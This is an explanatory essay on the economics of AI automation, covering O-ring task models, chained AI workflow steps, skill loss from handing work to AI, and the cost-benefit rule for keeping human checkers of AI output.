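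Learning can also make automating later tasks matter more than automating earlier ones. In *Workflows and Automation*, a working paper, the economist Philip Trammell notes that doing one task often makes a person better at related ones. Marginal Revolution's *The import of cross-task productivity* (2026) quotes his example of a programmer who spends half the day writing code and half debugging it. If AI writes the code, but the programmer debugs unfamiliar code half as fast, debugging fills the whole day and AI saves no time. In Trammell's model, workers keep doing some tasks that a machine could do because the practice helps them with related tasks that it can't. Once those related tasks are automated too, workers no longer need the practice, and output rises by more than it did when the first few tasks were automated.

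### Why the worker's value falls so late

The fifth task is automated long after the fourth because the worker can spend the whole day on it. Ignoring machine costs, once *q* exceeds 1.25, the best job that still includes a person has one human task, done at quality 5. That job's output is 5*q*^4, while AI alone produces *q*^5. The worker therefore adds 5*q*^4 − *q*^5, which is the human contribution measured in output instead of success rates.

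| AI quality (*q*) | Output with the worker | Output of AI alone | Worker adds | As a share of output with the worker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | 12.2 | 3.1 | 9.2 | 75% |
| 2 | 80 | 32 | 48 | 60% |
| 3 | 405 | 243 | 162 | 40% |
| 4 | 1,280 | 1,024 | 256 | 20% |
| 4.5 | 2,050 | 1,845 | 205 | 10% |
| 5 | 3,125 | 3,125 | 0 | 0% |

The amount the worker adds grows until *q* reaches 4, then falls to zero at 5. If AI quality doubled every year, this amount would rise for about 20 months from the first row of the table, then fall to zero in less than four months. A worker whose pay followed it would keep getting raises until shortly before becoming unnecessary.

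Comparing AI with the original worker is as misleading here as in the three-year example, because AI outperforms the worker as soon as *q* passes 1, long before the employer can do without the worker.

The last column, the worker's share of output, is a better warning sign because it equals 1 − *q*/5 and so falls steadily from the first row to the last. To measure it, however, an employer has to test what AI would produce without the worker, and has little reason to do so while the current arrangement is working so well.

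The difference between the last two columns also matters for how people have read the theory. Gans and Goldfarb show that labour *income* can rise under partial automation, but Marginal Revolution's *O-Ring Automation* (2026) took their paper as reassuring about labour's *share* of income. In the example, if workers earn exactly what they add, labour income rises 28-fold as *q* goes from 1.25 to 4, while labour's share falls from 75% to 20%.

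Actual wages might follow a different path, because pay also depends on bargaining. *The Last Ten Per Cent* (Gans) points out that when full automation becomes credible, the worker's contribution may still be growing while the firm's alternative to employing them improves. These opposing changes make the effect on wages hard to predict. Pay could even rise because the work has become less attractive. *Replaceable but Employed* (Gans, 2026) models people who find their work less meaningful when a machine could do it, and employers who have to compensate them for the loss, so a raise could be a sign that replacement is approaching.

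*Some (Labor) Economics of Artificial Intelligence* (Autor 2026) describes a similar switch for the economy as a whole. While some tasks still need people, the value of an extra hour of work grows as fast as total output, no matter how much of that output computers produce. Once machines can do every task, an hour of work is worth only the computing power it saves, and that amount stays constant while the economy grows. Labour's value therefore levels off in this model, whereas in the five-task job it falls to zero. The results differ because an economy can always use another worker somewhere, but an O-ring job has only one place for each task. Filling that place with someone worse than the machine lowers the value of all the other tasks.

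### Jobs with few tasks

In an essay for aleximas comparing truck drivers with consultants, Alex Imas and Soumitra Shukla argue that the number of tasks in a job is an overlooked factor in its risk of being automated away. A job with few tasks is more likely to disappear when a machine can do one of them well, and employers have more reason to pay for that machine. They also worry about warehouse workers, noting that companies abroad already run "dark warehouses" around the clock with almost no staff.

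The more tasks a job has, the less likely AI is to be able to do all of them. If AI had an 80% chance of being able to do any given task, independently of the others, it could do every task in 64% of two-task jobs, 33% of five-task jobs and about 1% of twenty-task jobs. The gap between jobs with few tasks and jobs with many would be smaller in practice, because one general-purpose model may become good at many office tasks at about the same time.

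The O-ring calculation gives less support than it seems to for the idea that jobs with more tasks are safer from AI. With *n* tasks, AI replaces the worker when *q* reaches *n*, so the threshold is ten for a ten-task job and two for a two-task job. But *q* is relative to the worker's original quality, and a person with ten tasks starts with only a tenth of the day for each. In both jobs, AI has to match what the person could achieve by spending the whole day on one task. If that level is the same, AI takes over the last human task at the same point in its progress. Any extra safety in a job with many tasks has to come from the cost of automating them all, or from AI being better at some tasks than others.

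How many tasks a job has is also partly a matter of convention. Kremer notes that one can describe a waiter as doing a single task with a skill of 0.97, or as taking the order, serving the food and collecting the money with a skill of about 0.99 each. For automation, the useful count is the number of parts a machine could take over separately.

A reader who commented on the essay drew a bleaker conclusion from the same incentives, summed up as a message to office workers: "you will be more and more valuable - until suddenly, you're not". The reader argued that firms will not pay to automate a twenty-task job until nineteen of the tasks have been automated elsewhere and only one investment remains. The job would then vanish overnight, while jobs with separable tasks would shrink at a steady and fairly foreseeable pace.

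The calculation above supports the idea that the job would end abruptly, but not that firms would wait until then to start automating. Because of the focus effect, the early tasks are worth automating even while the worker stays, and the firm in the example automates four of them long before it can do without the worker. People in such a job would see their work change a great deal, but they would have trouble telling whether the changes were making them more valuable for another decade or only another year.

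### How strong the focus effect is

All of this depends on how much better people do a task when they have fewer other tasks. Gong and Png (2022), in *Automation Enables Specialization*, tested this with supermarket cashiers in Singapore. Cashiers at conventional counters scanned, packed and collected payment, while those at new counters only scanned and packed because customers paid at a machine. Over 38 days, cashiers in four stores rotated between the two kinds of counter, so the study could compare the same people at both.

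Cashiers scanned items just over 10% faster when they did not have to collect payment, and the slower cashiers improved the most. Gong and Png measured only scanning speed, so this gain does not include the time customers saved because the cashier had less to do. Their explanation is that collecting payment takes mental effort away from scanning. At the conventional counters, a cashier who scanned 1% faster took about 0.66% longer to collect payment, which suggests that the two tasks drew on the same limited energy.

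The experiment is good evidence that the focus effect exists, and suggests that it may be modest in routine work. It measured speed and gave cashiers no extra time per item, so it doesn't directly test the O-ring model, in which extra time improves quality. Still, the model's assumption that twice the time gives twice the quality seems too optimistic.

The prediction changes considerably if this effect is weaker. Suppose each doubling of the time spent on a task improves it by only 10%. A worker who concentrates on one task out of five then does it about 25% better, instead of five times as well, so AI can replace that worker once *q* reaches 1.25. The amount the worker adds also no longer peaks late. It shrinks continuously as AI improves, and most of it is gone by the time AI matches the worker's original quality.

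Kremer's definition of skill leads to a similar result, because it measures the share of a product's value that a worker preserves, which can't exceed 100%. A worker who starts at 80% on each task can improve by at most a quarter, however much time becomes available. A late collapse in the person's value is therefore realistic mainly for work that keeps getting better with more attention, such as research or legal strategy. In work that is clearly either correct or not, such as data entry, the person's value should decline more gradually.

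The model also assumes that workers put the freed time where it is most useful. *But I Like Doing This! Enjoyable Tasks, Contracting, and Automation* considers O-ring jobs in which workers spend extra time on the tasks they enjoy. In the five-task job with two tasks automated at *q* = 1, output is 4.63 if the worker shares the freed time equally among the other three tasks, but only 3 if the worker puts it all into a favourite task. The employer can require a minimum amount of time on each task but cannot easily stop workers from doing more of what they like, and so has another reason to automate the enjoyable task.

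### Unequal tasks and redrawn jobs

Tasks in real jobs also take different amounts of time. If the last human task already took 90% of a truck driver's time, automating everything else would give the driver only about 11% more time for it. Even if the driver's performance improved in proportion, AI would have to drive only about 11% better than the driver originally did to take over. By the same reasoning, AI would have to be ten times as good as the original worker to take over a task that had filled a tenth of the worker's day. Whether one task dominates the job is therefore a firmer basis for Imas and Shukla's comparison than the number of tasks.

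AI is better at some tasks than at others. Suppose a job's output is the product of the quality of its five tasks, and AI does four of them at quality *q*. A person does the fifth at quality 5, and AI could do it at quality *s*. Keeping the worker then adds *q*^4 × (5 − *s*) to output. At *q* = 3, that is 324 if *s* is 1 and nothing if *s* is 5. While *s* is below 5, the worker's contribution grows without limit as *q* rises, so only progress on the fifth task can make them replaceable. An employer trying to predict replacement should therefore test AI on the *bottleneck task*, the human task that limits the role's output.

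The tasks in a job can change too. In May 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that if AI automates 90% of a job, everyone does the remaining 10%. Gans replies in *The Last Ten Per Cent* that lawyers in this position might instead have less legal work, and that firms might need fewer of them.

The O-ring model can produce either outcome. Suppose a law firm has five lawyers, each with one case made up of five tasks, and AI takes over four tasks in every case. The firm could keep all five lawyers, each doing the last task five times as well. Or it could keep one lawyer, who does that task for all five cases at the original quality. The choice depends on whether clients will pay for better work. If they won't, the firm can cut four of the five jobs even though AI still can't do the last task.

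Gans (2026), in *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation*, studies how firms decide which tasks belong in one job. In this model, the most expert task in a job determines the job's wage. Adding simpler tasks to the job wastes expensive time, but giving them to someone else forces that person to work out what has already been done. Automation tends to split a job if the machine has standardised connections, so that others can easily pick up the work. It can widen the job if running the machine requires knowledge that only the jobholder has.

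*The Last Ten Per Cent*, by Gans, gives the example of a hospital where AI reads X-rays. The hospital might have radiologists both advise other doctors and oversee the AI, or it might split these tasks into two roles. A person could therefore lose a job because the employer has redistributed its remaining tasks, even though AI cannot do them. Under the bundling model, rules could instead protect a senior job from being broken up, while the junior role that used to do the automated task disappears.

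These changes are mostly gradual in Gans's model, but they are sudden when the machine has standardised connections or when the number of separate jobs changes. The changes also make forecasts based on a fixed list of tasks unreliable. In an earlier version of the paper, Gans found that ignoring job redesign can bias estimates of AI's effects in either direction, so researchers have to measure how firms have redesigned their jobs.

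### When mistakes can be repaired

The model multiplies the quality of all the tasks together, so each further mistake of the same kind cuts the product's value by the same proportion. In much real work, further mistakes matter less. Kremer notes that clothes with slight imperfections sell at half price. In the model, a second such flaw would halve the price again, but a shopper who has accepted one crooked seam may hardly care about another. If so, many small mistakes by an AI system would reduce the value of its work less than the model implies.

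People can also find and fix mistakes before they cause damage. If AI does each of five tasks correctly 90% of the time, it gets all five right 59% of the time. Fixing half of the failures in each task raises that to 77%, and fixing nine in ten raises it to 95%. If only a person can fix the mistakes, doing so becomes the last human task. If AI can find and fix its own mistakes, it can take over the whole job even if it is much less reliable on each task than O-ring production seems to require.

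A person may also stay in the role as a backup, like a second pilot. Kremer points out that this reverses the usual O-ring relationship, because a backup is most valuable when the first pilot is weak. Suppose AI flies the plane and a person who succeeds 90% of the time takes over whenever it fails. The person raises the overall success rate by 9 percentage points if AI succeeds 90% of the time, but by only 0.9 points if AI succeeds 99% of the time. A backup's value declines as AI improves, and an employer can track the decline from the start by recording how often the person has to step in.

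## Workflows in which AI steps are chained together

A person who supervises AI can check its work after every step or only at the end. Checking only at the end takes less of the person's time, but a mistake in any step then spoils the result. In an *AI chain*, AI does consecutive steps and a person checks only the last output. Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, model how firms decide where to use such chains. They find that a firm may hand several steps to AI at once, including some that people still do better.

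### What a chain costs

In this model, a workflow is a fixed sequence of steps, and the firm must complete all of them to produce anything. A step is much like a task in the earlier models, except that steps are ordered. In a *manual* step, a person does the work without AI. In an *augmented* step, AI does the work and a person checks it. In an *automated* step, AI does the work and passes it to another AI step without anyone checking it.

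Demirer and colleagues give the example of a data scientist who defines a business question, finds the data, builds the analysis, drafts a report and presents the findings. Suppose the data scientist asks AI for a draft report and reads only the draft. Finding the data and building the analysis are then automated, and drafting the report is augmented. These three steps form a chain, while defining the question and presenting the findings remain manual.

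The model measures cost in human working time. A manual step takes a fixed amount. For an AI step, the person spends time instructing the AI and checking the output, and repeats this until an attempt succeeds. If AI succeeds with probability *q*, it needs 1/*q* attempts on average, so a step that succeeds half the time needs two. A chain succeeds only if every step in it does. If failures are independent, the chain's success rate is the product of its steps' success rates, so

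expected cost of a chain = time to check the last step ÷ (*q*₁ × *q*₂ × … × *q*ₙ).

O-ring production multiplies the qualities of tasks in the same way. In a chain of AI steps, adding a step doesn't increase the time needed to check the result, but it makes each attempt more likely to fail. Adding the step is worthwhile if the extra attempts take less human time than the step would take outside the chain.

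### Why AI may do a step that people do better

The researchers illustrate this with a workflow of three steps.

| | Time by hand | Time to check one AI attempt | AI's success rate | Expected time if AI does the step alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | 25 | 25 | 95% | 26.3 |
| Step 2 | 6 | 3.5 | 30% | 11.7 |
| Step 3 | 8 | 4 | 90% | 4.4 |

If each step is assigned separately, the person should do the first two and AI the third, which takes 25 + 6 + 4.4 = 35.4 units of human time. If AI instead does all three in a chain, an attempt succeeds 0.95 × 0.30 × 0.90 = 26% of the time. The person then checks 3.9 attempts on average, at 4 units each, which takes 15.6 units. Chaining cuts human time by more than half, even though AI fails at the second step 70% of the time.

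Most of the saving comes from the first step. AI does it almost perfectly, but checking the result takes as long as doing the step by hand, so using AI there helps only if nobody has to check. The second step is given to AI because it connects the first step to the end of the chain. Without the first step, chaining the second and third would take 14.8 units of time, more than the 10.4 they take separately. If AI's success rate on the second step fell below about 12%, the person would go back to doing it.

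A forecaster who compared people with AI one step at a time would expect AI to do only one of these three steps, but the firm already gains by handing over all three. Demirer and colleagues also prove that, if checking times and manual times stay the same, making AI more reliable at a step or its neighbours never moves that step from AI back to a person.

### What changes abruptly

To show the effect of better AI, the researchers consider only the last two steps of this workflow. They represent overall AI quality by a number α between 0 and 1. AI succeeds at the easy step with probability α and at the hard step with probability α^11, so at α = 0.9 it succeeds at the easy step 90% of the time and at the hard step 31% of the time.

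Doing both steps by hand takes 14 units. Giving AI only the easy step takes 6 + 4/α, and chaining both steps takes 4/α^12. The firm chooses the option that takes the fewest units, so it uses no AI while α is below 0.5, gives AI the easy step until α reaches about 0.92, and chains both steps after that. Demirer and colleagues call these switching points *reorganization thresholds*.

| AI quality (α) | Cheapest arrangement | Human time | Human time saved if α rises by 0.01 |
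|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | Person does both steps | 14.0 | 0 |
| 0.60 | AI does the easy step | 12.7 | 0.11 |
| 0.90 | AI does the easy step | 10.4 | 0.05 |
| 0.93 | AI does both in a chain | 9.6 | 1.15 |
| 0.95 | AI does both in a chain | 7.4 | 0.87 |
| 1.00 | AI does both in a chain | 4.0 | |

At the second threshold, the hard step passes from the person to the AI. Just below the threshold, the person spends 6 units of time doing that step and 4.3 checking the easy one. Just above it, they spend all of their roughly 10.3 units checking the chain. Total human time is the same on both sides because the firm switches at the point where the two arrangements take the same amount of human time. But a small improvement in the AI saves nearly thirty times as much human time just above the threshold as just below it.

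On the day of the switch, the person would go from doing the work to only checking it, but hours and headcount would stay the same. Hours would change soon afterwards. Demirer and colleagues compare this pattern to that of steam, electricity and computers, which brought modest gains until firms reorganised production around them.

Hours can fall abruptly if AI quality rises in steps, as it does when a company releases a new model. A release that raises α from 0.85 to 0.90 saves about 0.3 units of human time, and one that raises it from 0.90 to 0.95 saves 3.0. Hours can also fall abruptly if reorganising is expensive. A firm that waits until the chain would save at least 2 units switches at an α of about 0.94, and human time drops at once from about 10.2 to 8.2.

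These thresholds are easy to see in short workflows with very uneven steps, but the change is more gradual in a long workflow of identical steps. Suppose checking a chain takes an hour, whatever its length. If each chain has *k* steps and AI completes each step correctly with probability *q*, the expected checking time per step is 1/(*k* × *q*^*k*) hours. This is lowest when *k* is roughly 1 divided by AI's failure rate per step.

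| AI's success rate per step | Best chain length | Success rate of the whole chain | Human time per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 or 2 steps | 50% or 25% | 2 hours |
| 90% | 9 or 10 steps | 39% or 35% | 17 minutes |
| 99% | 99 or 100 steps | 37% | 1.6 minutes |
| 99.9% | 999 or 1,000 steps | 37% | 10 seconds |

Cutting the failure rate tenfold makes the best chain about ten times as long and removes about 90% of the human time per step. The best length grows one step at a time, though, so no single reorganisation is large. The last row is unrealistic because nobody could properly check a thousand steps in an hour. If longer chains take longer to check, firms keep them shorter.

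### The person at the end of the chain

Even perfect AI leaves 4 units of human time in the two-step example, because every chain in the model ends with a human check. The model therefore explains why people delegate longer stretches of work, but not, by itself, why a role would disappear. Dropping the final check is a separate decision that depends on how often mistakes get through and how serious they are.

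Still, a drop from 14 units to 4 would let a firm produce the same amount with less than a third of the workers. Someone else may also do the remaining check, because in the long-run version of the model the firm can redraw the boundaries between jobs. A worker's wage is proportional to the total skill the job requires, and an automated step requires no human skill. The cost of a job is its total skill multiplied by its total time, including the time the worker spends handing work over to the next person.

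This creates a trade-off. A broad job is expensive because the firm pays for all of the worker's skills all of the time, even when a professor is wiping the board. Narrow jobs avoid this but require more hand-overs. The researchers work through a case with three pieces of work:

| | Skill | Time | Hand-over time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| B | 1 | 2 | 0.5 |
| C | 2 | 2 | 0 |

In the cheapest design, one person does A and B and another does C, which costs 4 × 3.5 + 2 × 2 = 18. Three specialists would cost 18.5.

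If AI takes over A and leaves a check that takes as long as A did but requires a skill of only 1, three specialists cost 10.5 and the original design costs 11, so the firm splits the combined job. If AI instead takes over C and leaves a check that requires a skill of 0.2 and a time of 0.2, one person can do everything for 13.4, compared with 14.0 for two people, so the second role disappears even though a person still checks the AI's work.

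Demirer and colleagues therefore make no general prediction about whether AI will make jobs broader or narrower. Because jobs can merge in this way, a remaining human check preserves work for someone, but not necessarily for the person who does it now.

### Why the order of the steps matters

Two jobs can contain the same steps and still differ in how much AI can take over. In another of the researchers' examples, a workflow has two easy steps and two hard ones. An easy step takes 8 units by hand and 6 to check, and AI succeeds 70% of the time. A hard step takes 6 by hand and 3.5 to check, and AI succeeds 30% of the time. AI is not worth using for either step on its own, because the easy one would take 6/0.7 = 8.6 units and the hard one 3.5/0.3 = 11.7.

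If easy and hard steps alternate, no chain is worthwhile, and the person does everything for 28 units. If the two easy steps come first, AI can do both with one check, for 6/(0.7 × 0.7) = 12.2 units instead of 16, which reduces the total to 24.2. An exposure index would give the two workflows the same score, even though AI does half the steps in the second and none in the first.

In *How AI is reshaping workflows and redefining jobs*, Burnham reports the researchers' comparison of lecturing and tutoring. A lecturer prepares much of the material in advance, so AI can do several parts of the preparation in a row. A tutor keeps responding to the student, which breaks the work into short pieces. Peyman Shahidi, one of the researchers, told Burnham that a single step that is very hard for AI can undermine a whole chain. In the three-step example, however, a success rate of 30% was high enough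 because the chain saved so much time elsewhere. How hard a step must be to break a chain therefore depends on the steps before and after it.

To measure how scattered the suitable steps are, Demirer and colleagues define a *fragmentation index*. It is the expected cost of a simple plan that knows in advance which steps AI will get right at the first attempt and groups neighbouring successes together. When all checks take the same time and no step is quicker to do by hand than to check, reordering a workflow changes the index only through the sum

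*q*₁*q*₂ + *q*₂*q*₃ + … + *q*ₙ₋₁*q*ₙ.

A higher sum means lower cost. For steps with success rates of 70%, 70%, 30% and 30%, the sum is 0.79 in that order and 0.63 if the easy and hard steps alternate. Under the same conditions, the researchers prove that the index is always between 0.25 and 1.25 times the lowest achievable cost. Because this range is wide, the index is better for comparing workflows than for predicting the cost of any one.

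### Evidence from how people use AI

The model predicts that the steps people give to AI should cluster. Demirer and colleagues looked for this clustering in two datasets. The first covers 872 occupations and nearly 18,000 tasks from O\*NET. O\*NET doesn't record the order of tasks, so the researchers asked a language model, GPT-5-mini, to order them. The second is a catalogue of business processes, such as procurement and order management, with 13,482 steps in 525 groups. People who work on these processes documented the order of the steps.

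The researchers used Anthropic's data on conversations with its chatbot Claude to find out which tasks people already give to AI. By this measure, people used AI for 13% of the O\*NET tasks. The researchers matched each business step to the most similar O\*NET task and estimated that people used AI for 4% of the business steps.

Runs of consecutive AI tasks averaged 1.45 tasks in the O\*NET data and 1.16 steps in the business processes. Both averages were higher than when the researchers shuffled the order of tasks or moved tasks between similar workflows. AI tasks do cluster, but the runs are short, and most AI tasks have no AI task next to them.

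The researchers then compared similar tasks that appear in different occupations. People were about 11 percentage points more likely to use AI for a task if they also used it for the task immediately before or after. The difference shrank to between 4 and 6 points among tasks within the same occupational group or the same type of activity, which is still sizeable next to an overall rate of 13%. With the same controls, using AI for a task two places away made almost no difference.

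Evidence on whole workflows is mixed. Among business processes with the same share of exposed steps, those that were one standard deviation more fragmented had a share of steps done with AI that was 0.26 to 0.35 standard deviations lower. In the O\*NET data, the estimates were between −0.01 and −0.09, and none was statistically significant. Demirer and colleagues suggest that the effect shows up only where the order of steps is well measured. This is plausible, but the AI labels in the business data come from an imprecise match to O\*NET tasks.

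None of these tests measures chaining directly. A worker who uses Claude for two neighbouring tasks and checks each one looks the same in the data as a worker who checks only the second. When the researchers counted only tasks that users mostly handed over to Claude, rather than worked on with it, the neighbour effects were smaller and often insignificant. The effects may also arise because neighbouring tasks resemble each other, so a tool that suits one suits the next. The researchers describe their results as associations, not causal effects. The results make it likely that a task's neighbours matter, but leave open whether the effort of checking is the reason.

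### What people learn from the work they hand over

The learning effects in Trammell's *Workflows and Automation* are another reason automating related tasks together can matter. Handing over one task has a hidden drawback if doing that task kept the worker good at the others.

The programmer in his example divides the day equally between writing code and debugging it. Suppose debugging takes one and a half times as long when AI wrote the code. In an eight-hour day, AI then saves four hours of writing but adds two hours of debugging, for a net saving of two hours. AI that could also debug would save the remaining six. A forecast that assumed automating debugging would save as much time as automating writing did would therefore be too low by a factor of three.

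Machines could add to this effect if they also learn by doing. In his comments on Marginal Revolution, Trammell argues that automating two jobs could then have more than twice the effect of automating one, because machines can learn from each other's experience. Machines could also combine a wider range of tasks than any one person can.

The chain model assumes that the final check takes the same time no matter who did the earlier steps. In the two-step example, AI takes over the hard step once it succeeds at it about 42% of the time. If the person needed 6 units of time instead of 4 to check work they had no part in, AI would have to succeed about 62% of the time. Learning effects therefore delay the switch to a chain and give the firm more to gain from AI that can also do the checking.

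In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested whether people learn less when AI helps with the work. They gave 52 programmers two short exercises using Trio, a programming library that none of them had used before. Half, chosen at random, could use an AI assistant based on GPT-4o, which could write the complete solution to both exercises. Everyone then took a quiz on the library without using AI.

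The programmers with AI averaged 50% on the quiz and those without it averaged 67%, according to Anthropic, where Tamkin works. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, but the difference was not statistically significant. The gap in scores was largest on debugging questions, although Shen and Tamkin had not planned that comparison. They attribute the gap to the extra errors that people without AI made and had to work out how to fix. The median programmer ran into three errors without AI and one with it.

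How people used the assistant also seems to have mattered. Four programmers who let AI write all the code finished in 19.5 minutes on average, compared with about 23 for the group without AI, but scored only 39%. Two others, who had AI write the code and then asked questions until they understood it, scored 86% in 24 minutes. These groups are tiny and people chose their own approach, so the differences may reflect the programmers more than the method.

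The experiment supports one part of Trammell's argument, that people who hand over a task learn less about related ones. It did not measure whether they then take longer to debug real code written by AI. The whole session, including the quiz, took only about an hour, so it provides little evidence about whether experienced workers lose existing skills. There is little longer-term causal evidence. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) finds that newer cohorts of learners practise differently from earlier ones but cannot establish that AI is the reason, and it relies on Shen and Tamkin's experiment for the causal link.

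The assistant in the experiment was also a chatbot, so people had to ask it questions and usually read its answers. An AI chain is more autonomous, and Shen and Tamkin expect more autonomous tools to reduce learning further because users would take even less part in the work.

### If failures repeat or checks miss them

The cost formula assumes that each attempt has the same independent chance of success. In practice, AI may handle some cases easily and fail repeatedly at others. Suppose it succeeds 90% of the time on half of the cases and 10% of the time on the rest. Its average success rate is 50%, so the formula gives two attempts per case. The true average is 5.6, because the difficult cases take an average of ten attempts.

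A firm would not keep retrying forever. In the three-step example, suppose that AI either always or never succeeds in a given case, and that the person does everything by hand after one failed attempt. The chain then costs 4 + 0.74 × 39 = 33.0. Having the person do the first two steps and AI the third costs 35.8. The chain is still cheaper, but its advantage shrinks from 19.8 units to 2.8.

Chaining AI steps together is more attractive when failures are concentrated in the same difficult cases. If AI does each of ten steps correctly 90% of the time and the failures are independent, it completes all ten 35% of the time. If the same cases cause all of the failures, it completes all ten 90% of the time. Multiplying the success rates of separate steps can therefore underestimate how often AI would finish a whole job. Only tests of complete workflows, with several attempts at each case, can show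 whether failures are mostly independent or concentrated in the same cases.

The model also assumes that firms pay a fixed subscription, so AI's attempts are free. If firms pay for usage instead, long chains lose some of their advantage, because each failed attempt uses computing power on every step. In the three-step example, chaining all the steps is no longer cheaper than the original split once each AI step costs about as much as 1.9 units of human time. A more serious problem is that some work cannot be repeated. A person can reject a draft report and ask for another, but can't recall a payment or an email that AI sent in the middle of a chain. For such work, the chance of success at the first attempt matters most, and in the three-step example it is only 26%.

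Longer chains may also take longer to check. Demirer and colleagues argue that their mechanism would still work if each added step lengthened the check, as long as the extra time was less than the step would take on its own. That condition is too weak if the person spends the extra time on every attempt. In their three-step example, an extra 2.6 units of checking for each of the two automated steps would cancel the whole saving, even though those steps take 25 and 6 units on their own.

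The model depends most heavily on the assumption that the person always recognises a failure, which allows the firm to use chains that usually fail. Suppose the person instead misses one failure in twenty. If AI does only the third step, where it succeeds 90% of the time, about 0.6% of the accepted results are wrong. If it does all three steps in a chain, about 13% are wrong, because the person is just as careful but has many more failures to catch. The chain would then stop being worthwhile if a wrong result caused a loss equivalent to more than about 180 units of human time, roughly five times what the work takes without chaining.

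Checking could also get worse as chains get longer, if people who no longer do the earlier steps become less able to spot mistakes in them. If the person checking missed one failure in five, 37% of the results they accepted from this chain would be wrong.

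## When the human checker can be removed

In many automated workflows, the last task left to a person is checking the result and taking responsibility for it. Checking is worth paying for only if the person catches enough mistakes, but an employer may still need someone to be responsible for the result even if that person catches none.

Most AI systems in commercial use seem to be at this stage. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of 86 deployed systems in 26 fields. Of these systems, 74% relied mainly on people to evaluate the output, and 68% ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened.

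### The break-even rule

An employer gains from keeping the checker as long as

error rate × share of errors caught × loss per error > cost of a check.

Suppose AI processes insurance claims, an undetected error costs $5,000 on average, the checker catches 60% of errors, and each check costs $30. Checking then saves $3,000 per error on average, so it pays for itself if more than 1% of claims contain an error.

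| AI's error rate | Loss prevented per check | Net gain per check |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | $150 | $120 |
| 2% | $60 | $30 |
| 1% | $30 | $0 |
| 0.5% | $15 | −$15 |
| 0.1% | $3 | −$27 |

The human checker's contribution is the error rate multiplied by the share of errors caught, provided the checker never spoils correct work. If the checker also wrongly overturned 0.5% of correct claims, at a cost of $5,000 each, the break-even error rate would rise to about 1.8%.

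A person who does the work worse than AI can still be worth employing if they catch enough of its mistakes, as in the earlier three-year example.

The break-even error rate depends on the cost of an error. It is 10% if an error costs $500 and 0.1% if an error costs $50,000, so a firm with claims of many sizes would stop checking the small ones first. The firm would also remove checkers gradually if it could tell which results are doubtful. Suppose 1% of claims contain errors, and the most doubtful tenth of claims contain 80% of those errors. A check prevents an average loss of $240 on a doubtful claim and about $7 on any other, so the firm would check only the doubtful tenth and need far fewer checkers.

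Overall accuracy is a poor guide to how much checking a firm can drop. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* reports on two systems whose accuracy without human help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach a reliability target of 76%, one needed people to review 39.2% of its work and the other 29.6%.

### Why checking can stop paying quickly

If the checker always caught 60% of errors, halving the error rate would halve the value of a check. In practice the value probably falls faster, because people are bad at watching for rare events. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) summarises research finding that observers miss a larger share of signals as signals become rarer and the watch gets longer, and that operators check an automated system less as it becomes more reliable.

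Suppose the checker catches 60% of errors when 2% of claims contain one, but only 30% when 1% do. Halving the error rate then cuts the loss prevented per check from $60 to $15. If the share caught stays proportional to the error rate, checking stops paying for itself when the error rate falls to 1.4%, instead of 1%.

In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of people overseeing AI agents, several participants checked later tasks more thoroughly after seeing the AI fail, but the effect seemed to fade quickly. Participants checked less when the stakes were low, when they were short of time, or when the AI had written too much unfamiliar code to inspect. An employer could plant known errors to keep checkers alert and to measure what share they catch.

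Checkers may also lose the skill they need. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) models this loss as a cost that ordinary calculations of automation's benefits omit. A firm that ignores it may keep paying for checks that catch fewer errors each year.

Checks also slow down a fast process. If AI settles a claim in a minute but the claim then waits a day for a checker, the check accounts for almost all of the customer's wait. If that delay costs the firm $20 per claim, each check costs $50 in total. At an error rate of 2%, with 60% of errors caught, checking still saves the firm a net $10 per claim. A software update that halves the error rate and leaves the checker catching only 30% of errors would turn that gain into a loss of $35 per claim.

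### What keeps the checker in place

A few very expensive errors can justify checking long after ordinary errors have become rare. If one error in 1,000 costs $10 million, it adds $10,000 to the average loss per error, which lowers the break-even error rate from 1% to about 0.33%. At a 1% error rate, such a loss would occur once in 100,000 claims. A firm with 10,000 claims a year could easily go a decade without seeing one and conclude that the checker was unnecessary.

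Some work is also hard to judge. A badly drafted contract may cause no trouble until a dispute years later, so the employer doesn't know the error rate to put into the rule. Suppose it costs $1,000 to find out whether one piece of work is correct. To be 95% confident that the error rate is below 1%, the employer would need to test about 300 pieces and find no errors, at a cost of $300,000. If the human check costs $30 per piece, removing it would recover that money only after 10,000 pieces.

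But if quality is that hard to judge, a $30 check probably misses most errors too. An employer who keeps the checker in such work may be acting out of caution, without evidence that the checks help.

Liability determines who bears the loss. If customers bear $4,000 of each $5,000 loss, the firm loses only $1,000 and will stop checking once the error rate falls below 5%. Between 1% and 5%, checking would still prevent more harm than it costs, but the firm would have no financial reason to do it. Making the firm pay for the whole loss would give it a reason to keep checking until the error rate falls to 1%.

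Some laws require a human checker regardless of the costs and benefits. The European Union's AI Act requires that people be able to oversee high-risk systems effectively, and that organisations using these systems assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Such a law can preserve the job even if the checking is no longer useful, because someone with the right training and authority may still approve nearly everything.

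### Whether people improve on AI's work

The rule depends on checkers improving the results, but experiments show that adding a person can make them worse. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. To combine different kinds of scores, it expressed each difference in standard deviations, a measure of how much scores vary. People with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever did better.

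The average combines two opposite results. When people were better than AI, the combination outperformed both, beating people alone by an average of 0.46 standard deviations. When AI was better, adding people lowered its performance by an average of 0.54 standard deviations.

Both results appear in a set of experiments with the same design and equally accurate AI. In identifying fake hotel reviews, AI alone was 73% accurate, people alone 55%, and the two together 69%. In classifying pictures of birds, AI alone was 73% accurate, people alone 81%, and the two together 90%. Adding people lowered the AI's accuracy by four percentage points in the first task and raised it by 17 in the second. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at deciding when to trust AI.

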